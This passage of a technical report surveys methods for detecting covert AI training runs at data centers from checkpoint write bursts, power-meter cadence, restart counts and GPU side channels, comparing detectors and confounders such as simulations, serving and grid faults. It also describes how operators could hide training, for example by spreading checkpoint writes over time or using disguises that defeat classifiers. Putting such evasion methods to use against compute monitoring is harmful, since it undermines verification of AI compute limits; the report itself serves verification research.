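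FTIO can miss the period in a long record when a few irregular writes are much larger than the rest. This happened in one of the researchers' cases, a full day of a fluid simulation. When they limited the record to its first 56,000 seconds, about fifteen and a half hours, FTIO found a period of 77 minutes. Extra saves around restarts could cause the same problem in a long training record.

FTIO's default rule could also fail when bursts are very short. Short, regular bursts produce a basic frequency and many multiples of it with nearly the same power. For ideal three-second bursts every 258 seconds, more than twenty frequencies would have at least 80% of the strongest one's power, and FTIO would report no period. Averaging the record over 30 seconds first would remove most of these multiples. Bursts that fill a tenth of the interval, as in Lockwood's median job, should not cause this problem.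 These are calculations, and nobody has tested FTIO on such records.

The precision of the period depends on the length of the record. Over a record of length *D*, the frequencies that a Fourier transform can distinguish lie 1/*D* apart, so it can determine a period *T* to within about

*T*²/*D*.

For saves every 10 minutes, that is 100 seconds with an hour of data and about 4 seconds with a day.

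*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) analyzes traffic on the training network instead of storage. It was built for a cloud platform whose engineers can't see what their customers' jobs are doing. Switches record each data flow's start time, duration, size, source and destination, but not its contents. The software groups any two GPUs that exchange data within a minute, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. For each pair of GPUs, it uses sudden changes in the gaps between flows to find the boundaries between training steps. Flows of a single size within a step indicate that the GPUs are passing intermediate results, and flows of several sizes indicate that they are exchanging gradients. The end of each gradient exchange marks the end of a step.

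LLMPrism identified all 19 jobs on a cluster with 2,880 GPUs from one minute of data, and the engineers confirmed the result with the customers. In five jobs on 1,024 GPUs each, it classified every pair of GPUs correctly. Its timeline for another job of that size was within 0.3% of the job's own records.

LLMPrism's high accuracy is for separating training jobs from each other, not from other work, and its test included no serving. The first stage would also group the machines serving a model together, and it is unknown whether the later stages would reject that group. LLMPrism also doesn't use checkpoints. If a verifier added storage traffic to its input, the first stage would merge all the jobs that write to the same storage servers, so storage traffic needs to be analyzed separately.

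LLMPrism's alarms are more relevant to stalls. It flags a step that is more than three standard deviations longer than average. Jiang and colleagues report that engineers confirmed most of the slowdowns it found in production. A cluster-wide stall should appear as one very long step, and a fault restart as a gap in all of a job's flows.

| Method | Input | Test data | Result | Tested on AI training? |
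|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockwood's search | Write rate and used space | 22 training clusters | 931 jobs, accuracy not given | Yes |
| IOSI | Storage log and times of 5–10 runs | Three artificial programs, one simulation | Cross-correlation of 0.72–0.95 | No |
| FTIO | Write rate over time | Benchmarks, scientific programs, artificial records | Average error of up to 11% | No |
| LLMPrism | Flow records and a map of the servers | 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs in total, six jobs on 1,024 GPUs each | All jobs found | Yes, from traffic between GPUs |

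Lockwood's search comes closest to what a verifier needs because it finds training runs from checkpoint writes alone. But Lockwood applied it only to clusters already known to run training, so it has no measured false-alarm rate.

### Saves that stay local or arrive slowly

Operators who save at two levels already keep most checkpoints on the training machines for ordinary engineering reasons, and PyTorch supports this. If the run in the example sent only every tenth save to shared storage, the verifier would see a burst every 43 minutes, or about 33 a day instead of 335. The verifier could still infer the model's size from the size of each burst. If the operator sent no saves to shared storage, the verifier would see nothing at the storage servers or on their network links until someone copied the finished model out.

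However, most local solid-state drives count the total bytes written to them over their lifetime. If 2,048 servers share each 5.7 TB save equally, each server writes 2.8 GB at a time and nearly 1 TB a day. An inspector who read the counters on two consecutive days would see the increase, but not its timing or cause. The counters would not include saves held only in memory.

Spreading a save over time removes the burst but not the volume. If the operator sends 5.7 TB evenly over the full 258-second interval, the storage servers receive a constant 22 GB/s, and neither a faster counter nor a Fourier transform can recover the rhythm. However, a checkpoint is usable only once all of it has arrived, so a failure would destroy one and a half intervals of work on average instead of half an interval, an extra loss of 258 seconds. With a failure every three hours or so, the extra loss is 2.3% of the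 run. If local copies survive 95% of failures, as Lockwood's reading of Meta's record implies, it falls to about 0.1%.

An operator can therefore easily hide the bursts by writing checkpoints slowly, and some come close to doing so without trying to hide anything. In 39 of Lockwood's 931 jobs, writing filled more than half of the interval between checkpoints, and in one it filled 86%. The total volume written is still evidence in such cases, because an operator who claims only to serve models would have to explain why its machines write 1.9 PB a day.

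## Classifying a workload from the recorded trace

After recording a site's power or traffic, a verifier must decide whether the record came from training. Researchers have built several classifiers for this, and most are right at least 95% of the time in tests where the workload isn't disguised. They all rely on patterns that repeat within seconds. Checkpoints and restarts are much less frequent, so using them as evidence requires a longer record and a different kind of test.

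### Classifiers built from labeled examples

In the largest experiment, Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, with at most eight GPUs per run. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they logged nine counters reported by the GPUs themselves: power, temperature, two measures of utilization, memory in use, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the host computer.

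They cut the logs into overlapping 30-second windows and summarized each window with 166 features, such as the average power, its variability and how closely the signal matches itself a few seconds later. A random forest then classified each window by a vote of 400 decision trees, each built from a random sample of the data. They used all windows from a given run for either building the forest or testing it, so the forest couldn't score well by matching test windows to a run used to build it.

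The forest classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the windows from training workloads and mislabeled 3.06% of the others as training. It worked nearly as well on a GPU model absent from its examples.

The false-alarm rate of 3% applies to a single half-minute window on one GPU. A day contains 2,880 such windows, so a GPU that never trained anything would cause about 88 false alarms a day. In the test, 97.4% of alarms were correct, but that share depends on the test data, in which over half of the windows came from training. If only 1% of windows came from training, the same error rates would make about a quarter of the alarms correct. Rahman and Tajdari also had no recordings of a service answering many users at once, which is the main alternative that a verifier has to rule out.

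An operator who controls the software could falsify these counters, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings cover inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, plus 25 other tasks. A random forest with 30 features separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training."

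The clearest sign of training was the parameter update at the end of each step. During the update, the GPU mostly waits for its memory, so the current becomes quieter and its mix of frequencies changes. Accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. That left some 38,000 readings a second, thousands of times the rate of a facility meter.

Two features of this experiment matter for checkpoints and restarts. The inference recordings cover only prompt processing and omit answer generation, the longer phase of serving. The probe also doesn't respond to anything slower than 34 cycles per second, so it can't directly register a steady drop in current, and a stall would show up only as a change in the faster fluctuations.

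High accuracy on one set of recordings may not carry over to another. Kimpson built two forests from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on new recordings from an H200. One forest, which had learned from examples of both disguised and ordinary training, labeled every window of permitted prompt processing as training. The other, built without the disguised examples, mislabeled only 2.4% of these windows but missed one hidden run completely. Kimpson's copy of the method was less accurate than the original even on the original data (91% instead of 97%), which may explain part of the result.

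### Comparing the record with a declaration

Kimpson's own detector is trained only on recordings of permitted work, which cover an idle GPU, prompt processing and answer generation. It examines five-second windows that start one second apart. It uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and measures how many splits it takes to separate one window from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits. The detector flags a window that is more unusual than 95% of a second set of permitted recordings, and an alarm starts when it flags three of five consecutive windows.

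Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. On the test day, the detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared serving, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The false-alarm figure is weaker than it looks, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and serving for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms during serving, but a record that short is compatible with as many as six an hour.

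The results also depend heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of them entirely, the detector raised alarms almost constantly while that work ran, so a verifier would notice the mistake. When the same work was missing from the reference but present in the data that set the threshold, the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. A verifier can check for this failure by running known training and seeing whether the detector flags it, since the faulty version flagged only 0.17% of such training. References also go out of date quickly. With a reference recorded in a single session, the detector flagged 29% of answer generation on other days.

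An alarm from this detector means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Work unrelated to AI almost always set it off. That is the right behavior for a rule that bans all undeclared work, but an alarm doesn't show whether a large training run is under way.

### Tracking the cadence at a facility meter

At the level of a building, the parameter update is no longer visible, but the rise and fall of power with each training step may be. The rhythm drifts, because the slowest GPU sets the pace and its speed changes, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a tracker, borrowed from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, that follows a drifting rhythm. For a five-minute record, it works as follows:

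1. Subtract the average power and cut the record into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the previous one.
2. Use a Fourier transform to measure the strength *S* of the fluctuations in each of 23 narrow frequency bands between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Divide each strength by the median strength in the same frame and take the natural logarithm. The result, *L*, is 0 for a band of median strength and 2.3 for one that is ten times as strong.
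4. Choose one band in each frame to form a path. Add up *L* along the path and subtract a penalty of 1 for every band that the path moves between one frame and the next.
5. Find the path with the highest total and divide that total by the number of frames.

In symbols, with *N* frames and *k*ⱼ as the band chosen in frame *j*, the score is

*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − *λ* Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ],

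where the maximum is over all possible paths and *λ* is the penalty, set to 1. There are 23³⁶ paths, but the software doesn't need to try them all. It moves through the frames in order and keeps only the best path to each band.

A steady rhythm ten times as strong as the median scores 2.3. If the rhythm moved by one band in every frame, the penalties would total 35 and the score would be 2.3 − 35/36, or about 1.3. The tracker reports training when the score exceeds about 0.91, which happens in only 1% of simulated records without a large run. The best path in one simulated serving record scored 0.73. Checkpoints don't help the tracker, but they do it little harm. Even if a 30-second blocking save removed the rhythm from six of the 36 frames, the steady rhythm would still score 1.9.

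Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker at several levels of drift, each with 200 simulated records that contained a large run and 200 that did not. It detected every run when the drift was small or moderate and 96% when the drift was largest. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 59% at the smallest drift they tried. The 1% false-alarm rate comes from two false alarms in 200 records, so the true rate could easily be two or three times as high.

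The tracker needs two readings a second; with one, it detects only a third of runs. Two are enough only because the simulated meter lets fast changes through. A meter that sharply filters them out would need about 3.4 readings a second. More importantly, all the records are synthetic, and the tracker responds to any load with a similar rhythm, whether or not it is training.

Kimpson and colleagues judge a whole day by combining the scores of successive five-minute windows. For each window, they calculate *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 windows without a large run that score at least as high. They convert *p* into a multiplier, 1/(2√*p*), whose average is 1 if no large run is present. The test multiplies the multipliers together as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the windows are independent, a site without a large run has at most one chance in 1,000 of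 ever triggering the alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the test raised three false alarms.

A window that beats all 5,000 comparisons multiplies the product by 35, so two in a row are enough for an alarm. A window with no rhythm can at worst halve the product. A ten-minute restart overlaps at most three windows, so it divides the product by at most eight, which one good window more than offsets. The test therefore counts a restart as slight evidence against training, although a restart is actually a sign of training.

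A site's total energy use may not be enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that it should expose training, because processing the same number of tokens takes about three times as much energy in training as in inference, but a power meter doesn't measure how many tokens were processed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record can't exclude, as a fraction of what the hardware could do in the declared number format. Based on measurements from A100 GPUs, this fraction is 1.16 in the worst case, so energy alone may rule out almost nothing. It falls to 0.059 under the tightest conditions they consider, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work. Their method doesn't identify the kind of computation.

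### Detection rates against disguised training

All four detection studies also tested deliberately disguised training. The table gives the detection rates for these tests. Where a detector learned from examples, the rate covers only disguises that were not among those examples.

| Study | Disguises tested | Detection | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 20 families | 92.2% on average, 43% for the hardest | Not measured systematically |
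| Gargiulo and Kulp | 4 | At least 99% for three, 48–88% for the fourth | 28–69% of training speed |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 8 | At least 95% in 43 of 46 settings | 93% more computing for the most effective |
| Kimpson | 5 | At least 99.9% of windows | Not measured |

Rahman and Tajdari's forest detected unseen disguises 92.2% of the time on average, and the detection rates for the 20 families confirm this figure. Gargiulo and Kulp cite the average as 98.2%, but that is the accuracy on the whole collection. Two of the families came from an operator who had studied the detector. The forest detected one of them 43% of the time, the lowest rate of all, and the other 87% of the time. It detected one simpler disguise only 59% of the time. Once Rahman and Tajdari added a disguise to the examples the forest learned from, it detected that disguise every time. It also detected at least 99.6% of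 disguised training spread over several GPUs, which is encouraging because large runs need many.

Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in current during a parameter update raised detection of Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest-to-detect disguise to at least 98%. The dip may not show up in a summary of the whole recording.

In the simulations of facility power, the most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the day-long test still caught 87% of those runs within 24 hours. The 93% figure for the operator's extra computing comes from training a model with only 30 million parameters, and careful tuning reduced it to 81%. Nobody knows whether a large model would require a similar increase.

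Disguising the workload should also add restarts, because the number of hardware failures grows with total GPU-hours. A disguise that requires 93% more computing should nearly double the number of restarts before the model is finished. By the same reasoning, losing 28% to 69% of training speed would multiply restarts by about 1.4 to 3.2. Making the cadence harder to detect can therefore give the verifier more restarts to count. These estimates assume that the GPUs fail as often per hour as in ordinary training, which nobody has tested.

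### What a longer record could add

None of the four studies uses checkpoints or restarts as features. Rahman and Tajdari's 166 features, Gargiulo and Kulp's 30 and Kimpson's 25 describe the shape of the signal within a short window. "Ckpt" appears in Rahman and Tajdari's catalog, but only in the label of a disguise. Some of Kimpson's training runs include evaluating a checkpoint, but the detector has no feature for it. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, sites never save checkpoints or fail.

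A few features would change during these events, though they weren't designed to detect them. Rahman and Tajdari measure how quickly a job fills the GPU's memory in its first 30 seconds, and a restarted job would fill it again. They also measure the share of idle time, but they treat it as a sign of inference, so a window that fell inside a stall might look less like training than the windows around it.

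The recordings are also too short to reliably contain such events. Gargiulo and Kulp's 930 ordinary recordings total 78 minutes. Rahman and Tajdari's runs lasted less than three minutes on average, and Kimpson's about 23 minutes.

On Lablup's cluster, engineers logged 55 days of training on 60 servers. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a simple rule that divides this record into phases. An interval counts as a save if the servers together write more than 20 GB/s to shared storage, and as loading if the GPUs are less than 50% busy and the servers read more than 2 GB/s. Everything else counts as training.

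The rule found 523 checkpoints. During the main stage of training, the median gap between them was 133.5 minutes, with a standard deviation of only 5.4 minutes. The gap changed to 199 minutes and then to 81.5 minutes as the engineers moved to later stages with longer texts. GPU activity dipped during each save, which lasted an estimated 18 to 32 seconds. A save wrote about 1.3 TB in total, or 12.7 bytes for each of the model's 102 billion parameters, close to the usual 14.

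This rule assumes that a training run is under way, so it can't be used to detect one. On a serving site, it would label ordinary operation as "training" and might label the start of a server group as "loading". But its output suggests that a detector could use the regularity of the write bursts, their nearly constant size, and whether GPU power dips during each one.

Regular spacing between write bursts could be strong evidence of training. A day of Lablup's main stage contains at least ten saves, and so at least nine gaps. If bursts arrived at random, the chance that the eight gaps after the first would all be within 20% of its length would be less than one in four million, while saves as regular as Lablup's would nearly always pass this test. FTIO, a tool by Tarraf and colleagues that finds periods in storage traffic, could automate such a check, since it reports a confidence score along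 with the period. However, training saves need to be distinguished from backups and other scheduled jobs, which also run at regular times, and nobody has measured how often a serving site produces bursts of the same size at the same spacing.

A power record could support a similar test. For grid planning, Liu and colleagues describe a checkpoint by its usual timing, how much that timing may vary, and the share of power still drawn during the save. A verifier could search for dips that match this description, unless the operator fills them with inference jobs, as Ma and colleagues propose for smoothing the load.

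Kimpson's approach may also suit slow events. A verifier could record a serving site's usual drops and bursts, then look for departures from that pattern. The recording would need to last several weeks to cover maintenance, software updates and other rare but permitted events.

### A test that counts restarts

Restarts allow a more direct calculation because their frequency depends mostly on the number of GPUs. Suppose one run dominates a site, and the meter shows most of the load dropping for minutes at every restart. The chance of at least one restart in a period *T* is then 1 − e^(−*rT*), where *r* is the failure rate.

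At Llama 3's failure rate, this chance is more than 99.9% over one day for a run on 16,384 GPUs and about 95% over three days for a run on 2,048. At the lowest recorded failure rate, the chances fall to 95% and 67%.

The verifier also needs to know how often most of a serving site drops together. No published figure seems to exist, so the following calculation assumes that it happens once every 30 days on average, for example because of a network failure or a faulty software update. The chance of at least one such drop in a day is then 1 − e^(−1/30), or 3.3%. Dividing the two chances gives the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which a drop raises the odds of training:

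0.9996 ÷ 0.0328 ≈ 30.

For the smaller run watched for three days, the ratio is 0.945 ÷ 0.095, or about 10. The table shows how the classification of the larger run depends on the assumed spacing of drops at serving sites and on the verifier's prior probability that the run was training.

| Average time between site-wide drops at a serving site | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
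|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5.5 | 5% | 38% | 85% |
| 30 days | 30 | 24% | 77% | 97% |
| 100 days | 100 | 50% | 92% | 99% |

Training can therefore be unlikely or almost certain after the same drop, depending on the assumptions. If one in a hundred sites secretly runs training, a day with a drop is enough reason to investigate a site further but not to accuse it, even under the most favorable assumption in the table.

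Asking only whether a drop occurred wastes information. A run on 16,384 GPUs should stop about eight times a day, so a single drop is a poor fit. If the number of drops follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of *a* for training and *b* for serving, then seeing exactly *n* of them gives a likelihood ratio of

(*a*/*b*)ⁿ × e^(−(*a* − *b*)).

With one site-wide drop every 30 days at a serving site, the results are:

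| Drops seen | 16,384 GPUs, one day | 2,048 GPUs, three days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 24 | 51 |
| 3 | 5,600 | 1,500 |

Seeing exactly one drop in a day is now evidence against the larger run, because the probability of that is about 0.3% under training and 3% under serving. For a smaller run watched for three days, one drop favors neither training nor serving by much. A verifier who doesn't know the size of the suspected run has to average over the plausible sizes.

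The first row is powerful evidence that no large run is present only if every restart is visible. If there were a 5% chance that the operator's software keeps most of the GPUs working through a failure, a day without a drop would reduce the odds of training by a factor of about 19, rather than more than 2,000.

### Drops with a shared cause

The Poisson formula also assumes that drops are independent, but one fault can cause several. For example, a serving site with an unstable network may go down, recover and go down again the same afternoon.

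Suppose a serving site still has drops on about one day in 30, but half of those days have two or more. The chance of at least two drops in a day is then 1.6%, compared with 0.05% if drops were independent. For 16,384 GPUs, the likelihood ratio for two or more drops falls from about 1,800 to 61. If the verifier started with a 1% probability of training, this change in assumption alone lowers the probability after the observation from 95% to 38%.

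Training runs also produce groups of related drops. One automatic retry sequence on Lablup's cluster failed 30 times in a row, and counting those attempts as 30 independent faults would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. A verifier could treat drops less than an hour apart as one incident. This would also merge independent failures that happen to occur within an hour of each other, so the expected count for a run on 16,384 GPUs would fall from about eight a day to between five and six.

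Other signs of a restart add only limited evidence of training. Machines usually produce a burst of reads after a training fault as they reload the checkpoint, but a serving site also has to reload its models after an outage. If that reload produced a similar burst half the time, the reads would at most double the odds of training. The return of a regular cadence would be more informative, since ordinary serving shouldn't have one, but the cadence tracker has already counted that evidence.

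Watching for longer is a better way to get independent evidence, though it also has a limit. If drops on different days were independent, five days in a row with at least one drop each would give a likelihood ratio of about 26 million. But suppose one serving site in a thousand has a drop every day for some lasting reason, such as a scheduled nightly restart. Unless the verifier can rule that reason out, the ratio can't exceed about 1,000, however many days the verifier watches. With a prior probability of 1%, a ratio of 1,000 gives a 91% probability of training.

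## Ruling out other causes of bursts and pauses

Scientific simulations, ordinary model serving, maintenance and grid faults can all cause bursts and pauses like those of a training run. Training that the rules permit can cause them too, and is harder to rule out because it is the same kind of activity.

### Scientific simulations

Simulations probably resemble training runs more closely than any other data center workload. Many processors advance a simulated plasma or fluid one time step at a time, wait for each other, and save their state at intervals so they can resume after a failure. *Periodic I/O scheduling for super-computers* (2017) gives write patterns for the four programs that wrote most heavily on the Intrepid supercomputer in 2011. The last column shows what a verifier would infer by treating each write as a checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter.

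| Program | Computing time between writes | Data per write | Apparent model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence, first code | 70 s | 128 GB | 9 billion parameters |
| Turbulence, second code | 1.2 s | 236 GB | 17 billion |
| Astrophysics | 4 min | 423 GB | 30 billion |
| Plasma physics | 126 min | 34.3 TB | 2.5 trillion |

The plasma code wrote data about as often as Lablup's training run saved checkpoints. A verifier with only a storage log could easily mistake the plasma code for the training of a very large model.

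Uneven write sizes suggest that a job is not training, because full saves from one training run should be nearly identical in size. In a day-long record of Nek5000, a fluid simulation that Tarraf and colleagues used to test FTIO, most writes were about 7 GB, but others were 13, 30 and 75 GB. Equal sizes are weaker evidence in favor of training, because a simulation on a fixed grid also writes the same amount each time.

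Power records have the same problem. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (2021) covers Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge with a peak demand of 13 MW. In 69 days of summer, its power jumped 36 times by 4 MW or more, about once every two days. The largest swings within jobs most often repeated every 200 seconds, a plausible interval for blocking checkpoints. OLCF, the facility that runs Summit, says a swing can reach 7 MW in less than a minute and that large swings can recur many times in one job. However, 96.9% of Summit's jobs had no sharp rise or fall, so most simulations wouldn't be mistaken for a stalling training run.

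Simulations also crash. *Grid Accommodation of Dynamic HPC Demand* (Stewart, Clausen and colleagues) describes an abnormal termination on a Los Alamos supercomputer that changed the machine's power draw by 1.5 MW in less than a sixtieth of a second. A simulation that saves its state can reload it and continue after a crash, as a training run does.

Average power doesn't distinguish machine-learning jobs from simulations. *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads* (2023) found that simulations on the Perlmutter supercomputer typically drew more power than machine-learning jobs. The machine-learning jobs' power fluctuated periodically as they finished one pass through their training data and began the next. Large language models usually make few passes, so a verifier shouldn't expect many of these fluctuations from them.

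Job length is more helpful. Summit's scheduler limited even the largest jobs to 24 hours, and 80% of those in the largest class ended within 43 minutes. The load changes as jobs start and end. Power use by Frontier, another Oak Ridge supercomputer, ranged from about 2 MW to over 20 MW in March 2023. *Power-Aware Scheduling for Multi-Center HPC Electricity Cost Optimization* (2025) attributes this range to the changing mix of work. Weeks of equal saves, with power returning to the same level after every interruption, would be unusual on shared supercomputers like these.

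A company could still produce this pattern by running one simulation for months on its own GPUs. The classifier in *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (2024) recognizes unfamiliar supercomputer workloads with over 85% accuracy, but it needs a separate power profile for each job, which a meter on a whole building doesn't provide. The most direct check is to open a saved file. The Adam optimizer, used in training, keeps two sets of averages that match the model's parameters exactly in shape, and a simulation wouldn't need to store these.

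### Serving sites

*From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) reports that a serving site's total load normally rises and falls smoothly over the day as users wake up and go to bed. A sudden drop across a whole serving site is therefore unusual, but it does happen. The load on individual GPUs is much less steady. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes traces with irregular bursts during inference and repeated drops during training.

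Facebook's data centers lost their connection to users during an outage in October 2021. Facebook (2021) reported that power use fell by tens of megawatts at individual sites, and its engineers worried that a sudden return could damage electrical systems or cause new crashes. A verifier could recognize such an event because traffic to users falls at the same time, often at several sites. The servers also stay on, so most have nothing to reload.

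Software updates at a serving site usually look different from training restarts. Operators tend to replace servers a few at a time to keep the service running, so power should dip in small steps. Each group of servers then reads the model's 16-bit weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters, these take up 0.8 TB, compared with 5.7 TB for a full training state. But if each group reads its own copy, seven groups together read as much as one training reload, so the verifier also has to check the writes. A training run keeps writing new checkpoints, whereas a serving site reads the same file repeatedly.

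Saved attention caches are a newer source of storage traffic. While a model answers a request, it builds a cache of intermediate results for the text so far. AI agents return to the same text many times, so some operators keep these caches in storage to avoid recomputing them. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed coding tasks at DeepSeek that averaged 157 turns. Each turn added 429 tokens to an average context of 32,700, and the servers could read the other 98.7% from the cache. Reads should therefore exceed writes by roughly 75 to 1, whereas training usually writes more than it reads. The servers also write the cache in small blocks of about 64 tokens rather than in large bursts.

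These reads can be heavy enough to hide a training reload. In the design that Wu and colleagues describe, each server has a storage link of up to 50 GB/s. Twenty of these links at full speed carry 1 TB/s, so a 5.7 TB reload would equal less than six seconds of ordinary traffic.

Other serving sites barely use shared storage. *KVStream* (2026) tested a setup that kept caches on local drives and used the shared file system during inference only to load the model. Regular bursts of writes to shared storage would stand out at such a site. Cache reads do cause pauses. *TripleKV* (2026) found that up to 76% of requests waited for a solid-state drive before producing their first token. But each request waits separately, so these delays shouldn't lower the whole site's power at once.

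Large batch jobs, such as summarizing millions of documents overnight, can start and stop many GPUs together, but they write very little data. A billion tokens of generated text take up about 4 GB, less than a thousandth the size of a checkpoint for a model with 405 billion parameters.

### Backups, maintenance, cooling and demand response

Backups are regular and can be as large as checkpoints, but they usually run at fixed times of day, while training software saves after a certain number of steps or minutes and starts counting again after a restart. Lablup's gap of 133.5 minutes between saves doesn't divide evenly into a day, so the saves fell at different times each day. A backup also shouldn't make the GPUs pause.

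Maintenance can cause large drops. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported that scheduled maintenance on its Sequoia supercomputer could swing the load by 5 MW in a short time. Tests after the work can add swings. Stewart and colleagues mention memory tests on one machine that drew over 120% of the power its supplier had specified. A verifier who trusts the maintenance log can use it to explain such events, and can visit to confirm that the work took place.

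If cooling fails, GPUs slow down or shut off to prevent damage, and power falls across the affected hall. The order of the readings should distinguish this from a training stall. In a cooling fault, the coolant warms up before the power falls. On Summit, the cooling system took about a minute to respond to a jump in computing load, so in a training stall the power should fall before the cooling responds.

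Some sites also cut their power use on request, a practice called demand response. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia-backed trial shows AI data centers can flexibly adjust power use* describes a trial in which sites did this in near real time. NLR, a US national laboratory, describes a design by the company Verrus that includes large batteries and can respond to a utility within 10 seconds. If the batteries take over, the grid meter shows a drop while the GPUs keep working. The utility should have a record of each request, so the verifier can match the request to the drop without relying on the operator.

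### Grid faults

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV power line in Northern Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review* explains how this failure removed about 1,500 MW of data center load from the grid. Automatic switches tried to put the line back into service from both ends, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds.

Data centers have backup systems that take over when the voltage dips. Many return the load to the grid within seconds, so a grid-side meter shows what looks like a short stall. Others use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch the load back by hand. Some sites also count dips and typically move to backup power after three in a minute. In one incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then left the grid for hours. The computers could keep running on backup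 power, so a drop that looked like a long fault restart may not have interrupted any jobs.

A larger event of this kind, the July 2026 transfer of about 3,800 MW, happened in two stages. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states, said that an initial loss of 2,970 MW raised the voltage, which made more data centers disconnect.

A grid event is easy to recognize because it affects many sites at once. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 separate load points at 25 to 30 substations in the 2024 event, with losses of 2 to 85 MW each. One training job wouldn't stop at 60 unrelated places. The grid's frequency also rose to 60.047 Hz. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, published frequency and voltage records of the 2026 event that a verifier could line up with a site's power trace.

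Smaller faults may affect only one site, and a meter that takes ten brief readings a second could miss a 42-millisecond dip. But faster recorders are becoming more likely. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that NERC's Level 3 alert calls for fault recorders at large computing sites. The alert also calls for new reviews when a site switches from one kind of computing to another, which could interest a verifier.

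Grid faults are too rare to explain the roughly eight stops a day expected from a run on 16,384 GPUs. PJM lists three events of 1,500 MW or more in the Virginia area in about two years. Mughees and colleagues report 26 events in Texas over 33 months, each involving more than 100 MW of cryptocurrency mining.

A grid fault can also crash a training run by cutting power to some servers or stopping the cooling. The verifier should then leave the drop out of the restart count but still look at what follows it.

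### Permitted training and compute limits

Burst size can't show that a run exceeds a compute limit, because fine-tuning can produce checkpoints as large as those of the original training. Fine-tuning all 405 billion parameters of a model on 100 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. This is far below the draft treaty's lowest threshold of 10²² FLOP. Llama 3's main run used about 150,000 times as much compute as this fine-tuning would, but a full save is 5.7 TB in both cases.

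Many fine-tuning jobs write much smaller checkpoints than jobs that train the whole model. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) used a common method that freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. If these matrices contain 100 million parameters, a checkpoint is 1.4 GB, compared with 980 GB for all 70 billion parameters of the model they tested. They published power profiles of training, fine-tuning and inference, but their fine-tuning jobs ran on at most 64 GPUs.

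The number of restarts better indicates how much computation a run has performed, but the estimate of about 14 stops before a run reaches the treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is based on Llama 3's failure rate and speed. At the highest failure rate among established GPUs, a run of exactly 10²⁴ FLOP would stop about 26 times on average, with less than a 1% chance of 40 or more stops. A verifier who waited for 40 stops could therefore be fairly confident that the run was over the limit, but by then a run on the most reliable GPUs would have performed nearly eight times the permitted computation.

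Even that margin is based on GPUs as fast as those used to train Llama 3. If new accelerators failed as often as Microsoft's did at first, a run could stop about 100 times before reaching the limit.

Run length is probably the best guide if the verifier knows how many GPUs the run uses. A drop of 11 MW each time the run stops suggests about 16,000 H100s. At Llama 3's training speed, these would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 hours and 10²⁶ in about 177 days. The operator could claim that the GPUs work less efficiently, so the verifier would need evidence of their speed.

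Several permitted jobs in a row can look like one long run, but the amount of data read between them should help distinguish the two. A new fine-tuning job loads the 16-bit weights, which take up 0.8 TB in this example, whereas a continuing run reloads the full 5.7 TB training state. An operator who split one large run into apparently separate jobs would have to reload the full state each time or lose the optimizer's averages.

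Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts at a task, shows signs of both serving and training. In the cycle Wu and colleagues describe, the model generates many attempts, a second model scores them, and the software updates the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. During generation, the site may read saved caches heavily, as a serving site does. Power use may then change across the whole cluster when the update begins. Full-sized saves would still show that the job is training.

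Generating text takes only about a third as many operations per token as training on it, and GPUs spend much of the generation time waiting for memory. Estimates based on restarts and run length would therefore overstate the computation in reinforcement learning. A verifier enforcing a limit would need to know how the job divides its time between generation and updates.

### Testing the order of events

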